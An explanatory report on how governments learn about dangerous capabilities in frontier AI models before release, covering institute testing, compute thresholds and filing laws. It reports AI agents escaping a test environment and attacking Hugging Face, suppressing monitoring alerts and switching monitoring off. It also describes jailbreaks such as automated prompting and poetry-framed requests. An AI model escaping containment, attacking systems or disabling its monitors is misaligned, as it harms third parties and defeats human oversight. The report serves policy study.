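# How governments learn about dangerous AI capabilities before deployment, and how much of the evidence becomes public

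## What governments need to know about a new AI model, and when

A company that builds an advanced AI model learns what the model can do before anyone else. Its engineers watch the test scores during training, and its staff use the finished model at work. Customers and the public get access later, often after weeks or months. Governments have reasons to want the knowledge sooner. For example, if a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, hospitals and power companies need time to repair their systems before criminals can use it.

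These companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Laws often set the threshold by training compute, the amount of calculation used to make the model. Governments and developers each know things the other does not. Government institutes have national-security information that developers lack, which CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* treats as a main reason for involving the institutes in testing. For example, a company's own biologists can see that a model answers questions about a pathogen well, but someone with access to classified files may be able to tell which of those answers would remove a real obstacle for a weapons maker.

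### Capability, safeguards and harm

A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, for instance trained refusals, filters and account monitoring.

Governments have to measure a model's capabilities and safeguards separately, because a refusal is very weak evidence that the model lacks a capability. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes a test in which staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The model had been able to produce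 that answer all along, and only its safeguards had prevented it. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

An evaluation is one or more tests of what a model does under chosen conditions. To measure capability directly, evaluators want a version without safeguards, and developers frequently supply one with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST is the US standards agency, and CAISI is its AI testing centre.) Even then, a low score is hard to interpret because it depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. A tester who allows one attempt and no tools may record a failure on a task that a patient attacker could get the model to complete.

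Test results alone do not show that a model will cause harm. A plausible recipe may not produce a working weapon, and a model that can break into a practice network may fail against a well-defended one. When UK AISI published its first survey of test results, the UK government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the figures describe controlled tests and are not an assessment of real-world risk.

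A government therefore needs to know how much a new model can do with its safeguards off and how much effort it takes to get past them. It also needs to know who will have access to the model, whether outsiders will be able to copy it, and how well the likely targets can defend themselves. The developer is best placed to answer most of these questions, but not the one about targets.

### From training to public release

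During training, the developer holds almost all the information about a model, including its data, computing budget and the scores of intermediate versions. It is unclear how much the UK's AI Security Institute sees at this stage. The institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. Both may be true if the access covers safety methods but not training. Because nearly every decision is still open, a government could in principle set rules on protecting the model from theft or order a pause, though in practice it may have no power to do either. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a House of Commons committee counted weak controls on training, testing and internal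 deployment among ten gaps in British safeguards and asked for a regulator that could pause high-risk training.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff start to use the model, for example to write code or run experiments. The developer learns things from daily use that test scores do not show, but a government may still have heard nothing. A model can already do damage at this stage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools for other developers. This happened during OpenAI's own testing, with no customer involved. At this stage, governments can usefully decide how securely the company must isolate the model and whom it must tell if the model escapes.

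The next stage is pre-deployment testing, if the developer agrees to it. Someone other than the developer evaluates the model before it reaches customers or the public. This is the first stage at which the government has its own results. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and a task force of experts from several agencies gave it feedback. At this stage, officials can warn the people who defend government networks, and the developer can still fix weak safeguards before release. All such results are limited, however, because the developer may keep changing the model after the testers finish.

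Some developers then release a model to a few chosen customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, which it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. At this stage a government can try to influence which customers get access and how long defenders have to prepare, and it can delay the wider release. The Trump administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

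After public release, anyone can test the model, and outside researchers regularly find gaps that the developer missed. Academics in Italy got bomb-related instructions from one model by writing their requests as poetry. A government's remaining options depend on how the company released the model. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people can download and copy them, and nobody can reliably recall the copies. Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI also assessed that model, but could not have had it withdrawn, whatever it found.

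As a model moves from training to release, governments get better evidence about it but have fewer options for acting on it. A test of a half-trained model may be a poor guide to the final product, and by the time thousands of users have shown what the product can do, it has already been released.

### How the evidence reaches a government

Evidence about a model can arrive in seven ways:

- A developer notifies an authority that it is building or about to release a model that meets a legal threshold.
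- Developers write safety reports, some of them public, like the system card that describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, and some confidential.
- Government staff test the model themselves.
- A regulator uses a legal power to demand documents, answers or access to the model.
- An outside auditor checks the developer's claims and reports the result.
- An employee tells an authority about a danger that the company has not disclosed.
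- After something has gone wrong, the developer or the victim files an incident report.

Most of the government testing falls to two bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, and both of them work by agreement with the companies.

### The founding of the two institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. In July, leading American developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, promising outside testing before release and more openness about risks. In November, Sunak announced the institute at an AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside NIST the same year.

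In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute, and they later ran a joint pre-deployment evaluation. The British institute was still small, with just over 30 technical researchers at the time of the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). In August 2024 the American institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic.

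Both bodies have since changed their names. The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" on 14 February 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), presenting the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". But CAISI stayed inside NIST and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, continued to evaluate models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, which renegotiated theirs, five developers now have agreements.

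In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. By 12 October CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it from 2025 and 2026 uses the name CAISI. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. There is also a classified review of cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409.

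### Money, staff and legal standing

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. The institute's website still lists its funding as £66 million a year. The chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million in his 2026 Budget, but HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not state over how many years, so the new annual figure is uncertain.

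Congress gave CAISI a regular budget of $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the money available to CAISI this year at about $15 million because it includes half of a temporary $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which CAISI receives over two years. The loan is probably the award that GSA announced in July 2024 in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*.

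The same difference explains why comparisons with Britain vary. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. At about $1.33 to the pound, the first ratio matches £60 million ($80 million) against $10 million, and the second matches £66 million ($88 million) against $15 million. Neither ratio includes Healey's extra £120 million.

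UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026). Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but gives no exact headcount for either. CAISI's total of 40 evaluations cannot be compared directly with UK AISI's count of models, because one model can go through several evaluations.

Neither institute can compel a company to do anything. UK AISI has no regulatory power and no statutory right of access to models. The Commons committee wants it to remain a source of technical evidence, and wants a separate regulator created with the power to delay or prohibit deployment. Ministers have not adopted this proposal. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced new protections. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*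 that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

CAISI's position is weaker still, since no law sets out its tasks and an administration can reorganise it at will. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST now fills in. CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House could alter or mute their findings to suit the industry. Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

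Voluntary access can also depend on a third party. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, UK AISI confirmed in a letter that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name them all. Asked about future access, he was confident about the latest generation but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

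## Notices and safety reports that developers must file

A government has to know that a model exists before it can test the model or ask questions about it. Companies rarely announce training runs, and a data centre looks the same from the outside whatever its computers are working on. Some governments therefore require developers to notify them once a model passes a certain size. Several also require safety reports, which contain much more than a notice but usually arrive only when the model goes on sale.

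### Compute thresholds

Regulators need a measure of a model's size that works before anyone knows what the model can do, and most have settled on training compute, counted in operations (single additions or multiplications). Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Such a model is classified as having systemic risk, and its developer must do extra testing and reporting.

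The next article requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it (European Commission, *Article 52*). Companies reserve computing time long before a large training run, so they can usually tell before training ends whether a model will reach the threshold. Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the same reasoning. The Commission may therefore hear of a model months before its launch, but the notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold and need not contain any test results.

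California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Neither law requires a developer to announce a particular model while it is still in training.

A developer can count operations from its hardware records. For planning, and for outsiders who have no such records, there is a standard approximation:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in operations, N is the number of parameters (or weights) in the model, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of training operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies a number by the parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for those N is the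 number of active parameters, meaning those that a single token uses.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This amount of training compute is 20% above the European threshold, so the developer has to notify the European Commission. It is about an eighth of California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To reach that threshold with the same network, the developer would need to train it on roughly 167 trillion tokens.

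The formula leaves out some of the computation used to train current models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the training process rewards the successful ones. Producing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, even if the developer discards it. If the model above produced 20 trillion tokens of attempts, this would add 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the original total. The New York law counts this later training, so a model that is below a threshold when its main run ends can cross it months later.

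### What the thresholds miss

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its December 2024 model V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the European threshold, yet V3 competed with the leading American models of its time. Better algorithms and cleaner data let developers build more capable models with the same compute. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of another developer's large model, which gives the small model abilities that came from the other developer's compute.

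Training compute also doesn't measure what users add later, such as tools, more time or software that coordinates several copies of a model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks because of their reach, their scalability or the "scaffolding" (software of this kind) around them. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) likewise say that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

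Both state laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use. They therefore exclude specialised models, such as one trained solely on genetic sequences, even if the model could help someone design a pathogen.

Compute thresholds are practical because a company can calculate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test, and because they spare small firms the paperwork. The EU can also correct mistakes in how its threshold classifies models. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk whatever its compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and a developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it should not be classified that way. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can request a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence. In California and New York, the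 threshold is written into the statute. A compute threshold is a reasonable first filter when a regulator can add individual models, but it is considerably weaker without that power.

### The federal reporting rule of 2023

The United States had a national notice rule for about fifteen months. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 and based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so the rule could also cover specialised models trained with less computing power.

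Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their current and planned training, how they protected it from theft, who held the model's weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and capacity. These requirements applied whether or not a company sold anything, so they covered models that existed only inside a laboratory.

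In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports under this duty. It had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The state laws use the same 10²⁶ figure but do not require developers to report planned training runs.

### The main filing duties

The laws now in force or about to take effect ask for quite different documents.

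| Rule | Who must file | What they write | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Notice that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed its safety chapter | Model Report | AI Office | By market launch, with a short extension in some cases |
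| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework and transparency report; summaries of risk from internal use | The public; for the summaries, the Office of Emergency Services | Framework reviewed yearly; report by deployment; summaries every three months by default |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | The public; for the summaries and statement, a new state office | As in California; registration by 1 January 2027 |
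| China, interim measures on generative AI | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | Before public launch |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Ministry of Science and ICT | Duty in force since January 2026 |

### The European Model Report

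The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce the risks, but gives little detail on how. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides that detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office by other means that it does.

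Signatories write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model's design, capabilities and tendencies, and how the company expects people to use it. It also includes the results of the company's tests on four kinds of risk: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. For each evaluation, the company includes at least five randomly chosen examples of what the testers typed and what the model answered, so that an official can see whether the model really failed or the question was badly designed.

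The developer must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. This is probably the most useful part of the document for a regulator. If a developer writes that a model is safe because it cannot carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and an outside tester later shows that it can, officials know which claim is false. The developer must also attach reports from independent evaluators or explain why there are none.

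A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after launch if it sends an interim version straight away. The Commission may therefore have only a partial account of the risks when customers first get access, even if it has known of the model since before training. The signatory generally has to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

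### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It is much closer to California's law than the bill the legislature first passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

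Both laws address catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. A risk qualifies only if a model could contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The contribution must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

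Large developers have to publish a framework that explains how they manage these risks. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors and how it reviews risk before using a model extensively inside the company. Each company, rather than the state, sets the level of danger that calls for action, but failing to follow its published framework is itself a violation of the law.

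This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, because a precise promise is easier to break. The legislators partly addressed the problem by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see when a promise gets weaker.

The transparency report is due by the time a model is deployed. Developers with revenue of $500 million or less have to give only the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Larger developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but few customers can therefore release a very capable model without reporting on its dangers.

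A system card satisfies the requirement, and most large developers already published one, though not always on time. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. Such a delay would now be hard to defend in California. But developers can publish the report on launch day, so the law gives officials no more warning than it gives the public.

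The exception, which the public never sees, is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of frontier models. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, developers send this summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify in writing. New York also allows a different schedule, but the state has to agree to it. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, current guidance from the state sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each quarter, so the summary for the first quarter of 2027 would be due at the end of April.

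How much officials learn from the summaries depends largely on the company. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", but the company decides what to assess and how, within its own framework. It does not have to list the models it uses internally or run a minimum set of tests.

New York also requires large developers to register by 1 January, through a portal that the state opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Without a current disclosure statement, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contacts for officials. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if something material changes. The statement does not cover what a model can do, so officials will know whom to contact about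 a dangerous model but will not learn from registration that one exists.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the state's Department of Financial Services, receives all these filings. It is new and still small. Its first full-time employee was appointed only in September 2026, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although existing department staff were already working on the law. The large developers fund the office through a shared levy. A new research centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and review the companies' frameworks with DIGIT, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

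The California office that receives the reports also started slowly. In early 2026 it had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Keshav Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states whose officials receive no reports.

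The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and the biggest developers earn many times the threshold. Developers probably comply more to avoid embarrassment and the legal risk of having made a false statement than to avoid the fines.

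### China and South Korea

Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, China requires companies to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion or mobilise people. Companies apply first to the regulator's provincial office and then to the national one. In practice, they cannot launch the service until the regulator accepts the filing, so the requirement works much like a licence.

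The tests in the filing mostly cover what the model will say. A 2024 technical standard, since replaced by a national standard, listed 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and infringement of intellectual property. It called for at least 2,000 test questions, with acceptable answers to at least 90% of those sampled. Providers also needed at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. These questions test a model's safeguards, not its dangerous capabilities. The rules exempt services that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a model used only internally needs no filing.

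South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These requirements are closer to the European model than to the Chinese one. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year for fines.

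### How good the reports are

A report's usefulness depends on what the developer puts in it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each item of information that a company disclosed about how it built its flagship model, what the model can do and how people use it. The average score was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

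The companies whose models worry governments most scored in the middle or lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41, OpenAI at 35 and Meta at 31. Part of the fall from 58 reflects new indicators and newly added companies, so it does not show that every developer became more secretive. The index also measures disclosure in general, much of it unrelated to dangerous capabilities, and does not measure whether the information is true. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, so regulators enforcing filing laws with compute thresholds have few public figures for checking what developers tell them.

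The index came out just before SB 53 took effect. The first public allegation of a breach followed within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model "High" in cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework also required models with that rating to have safeguards against behaving deceptively or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

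OpenAI answered that those safeguards are necessary only when a model combines high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously for long periods, and that it had no evidence of this second ability in the model. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The disagreement was therefore about how to interpret OpenAI's own wording. When a company's promise is vague, a regulator will find it harder to reject the company's interpretation.

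In a much larger dispute, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about how securely it tested its models. Its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. One likely reason is that those laws cover how a company runs its tests and allow a court to order changes, whereas SB 53 mainly penalises missing or false documents and failures to follow a company's own framework.

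OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

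### Internal deployment

The attack on Hugging Face also exposed the largest gap in the filing rules, which is that a company can use a model for months on its own most sensitive systems before a transparency report is due. One of the two models involved was still unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The report is due only when a model is deployed, and RAISE defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, not counting access given mainly for development or evaluation.

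European law has a similar gap. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the duty to give notice before training ends. The sensible reading is that a developer planning to sell a model must notify the Commission early, but a developer planning to keep the model for itself may be able to argue that the duty never arises. Recital 97 narrows that argument somewhat, because a model that a company uses internally can count as being on the market if it is essential to a product for others or affects people's rights. It is unclear whether a model that writes the code for the next model is "essential" in this sense.

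*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research, gives two reasons to worry about this period. First, a company may use its best model to speed up its AI research, and if that model has hidden aims, it could pass them on to its successors or weaken the controls on itself before anyone outside the company notices. Second, a company could pull far ahead in secret and gain power that governments learn about too late to check.

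They proposed that companies extend their safety frameworks to cover internal use and include tests for deceptive behaviour. Each company would record who may use an internal model, for what purpose and with which permissions, and a technical team and an oversight board would supervise this use. The company would tell selected outsiders, including government bodies, what the model can do and how the company uses it, and would plan with governments for emergencies.

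At the time, this argument was largely about the future. Evidence since then supports its main premise, that models can get out of control inside a company before release. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta does not claim in the complaint that these incidents were all alike, and some may have been minor. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

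Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in September, but OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents by the time of the suit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state says in its complaint that OpenAI supplied public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outside parties. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. California already required quarterly summaries of internal risk, yet its attorney general had to subpoena OpenAI for basic facts. This suggests that the summaries, which go to a different agency, are a poor substitute for a record of what has gone wrong.

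*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules treat internally deployed models and finds three weaknesses. The rules' definitions leave room to argue that an internal model is out of scope. Assessments happen at fixed points, but companies keep changing the models between them. Regulators also know too little about internal systems to know when to ask about them.

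The second of these is the hardest to repair. A large developer may produce a new version of a model every few days, and a duty to report each one would overwhelm an office the size of DIGIT and create a steady flow of documents worth stealing. A narrower trigger would avoid most of this. For example, a developer might have to notify the state when an internal model first crosses one of the danger levels in the developer's own framework, or when the developer first lets the model work on important systems without a person approving each step. The developer would still decide whether the trigger had been met, and it would have a reason to set the danger levels high.

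On 18 November 2026, two days after the lawsuit, California recommended further legislation, including safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026). Ongoing oversight could cover the months of internal use that a report on launch day leaves out, but the legislature has not yet acted on the recommendations.

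## How a government tests an unreleased model

A safety report contains only the results the developer chose to include. A government that wants its own results before release has to test the model, which requires the developer's help. Two detailed accounts of such tests are public: US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on OpenAI's o1. (US AISI became CAISI in 2025.) Both models are long out of date, but the testing steps are probably much the same today.

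### The agreement

Testing starts with a memorandum of understanding between the institute and the developer. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

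CAISI's current agreements with five developers support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement. The Commerce Department later removed the announcement from its website.

Neither announcement specifies how long CAISI has with a model, which versions it can request, or what the procedure is if it finds something alarming. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations suggest the arrangement works well enough for routine use, but it is voluntary, so a company could presumably cut a test short.

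CAISI chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, the interagency group that gives it feedback on its evaluations. The founding members in November 2024 were the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Energy Department brought in ten of its national laboratories, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

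Members develop new tests and carry out joint risk assessments and red-team exercises. In the o1 test, cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's actions and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the results meant for real operations, neither of which an automatic score measures.

### Choosing a version

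A developer makes many versions of a model before release, and testers have to work with one or a few of them. A late version is closer to what customers will use, but an early one leaves more time for testing. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes one option, which is to do most of the work on "proxy" models that are available earlier and resemble the final model, though nobody has settled how close the resemblance must be.

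The early version of o1 that US AISI and UK AISI tested made mistakes when it used software tools and formatted its output badly, so the testers had to write workarounds. It also lacked some safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version. The institutes warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher on many of the tests. A low score on an early version is therefore weak evidence that the released model will be harmless.

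### Kinds of access

Access determines which questions a test can answer.

| Access | What testers can do | What it can reveal | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Send requests as a customer would | How the finished product behaves | Whether a refusal hides a capability |
| Reduced or removed safeguards | Ask for harmful help without being refused | The underlying capability | How well the public version is protected |
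| Visible reasoning | Read what the model writes before it answers or acts | Why an attempt failed, or whether the model noticed the test | Whether the written reasoning is what led to the answer |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | What a determined user could add, or strip away, by training | Whether better training data would achieve more |
| Model weights | Run, inspect and alter the model on their own computers | How the model works internally, and results that the developer cannot observe | Whether the testers have the staff and computers to find what is there |
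| Classified facilities | Use secret test questions and threat information | Whether the model removes obstacles known only to governments | Whether outside scientists would agree with the findings |

UK AISI asks for two versions of each model: the one the developer will release and a "helpful-only" one not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also asks to switch other safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, talk regularly to the developer's engineers and see the developer's own results.

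Two companies have described the access they give government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that UK AISI received helpful-only versions of its models, prototype safeguards and internal policy documents. OpenAI also let the testers read the reasoning of the separate models that monitor conversations for biological misuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists model versions ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, design documents, and live scores from the filters that screen conversations. Neither company lists model weights among the things it shared.

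Developers have good reason not to share a model's weights, because a thief who copied them would have the whole model. But if the model stays on the developer's computers, the government has to send its test questions there. The developer could then learn what the government tests for, and the questions could end up in the next model's training data. UK AISI therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests. It also protects the companies' secrets by limiting access to named staff and giving each company and test a code name.

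A technical solution might eventually protect both sides. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

### What each type of test measures

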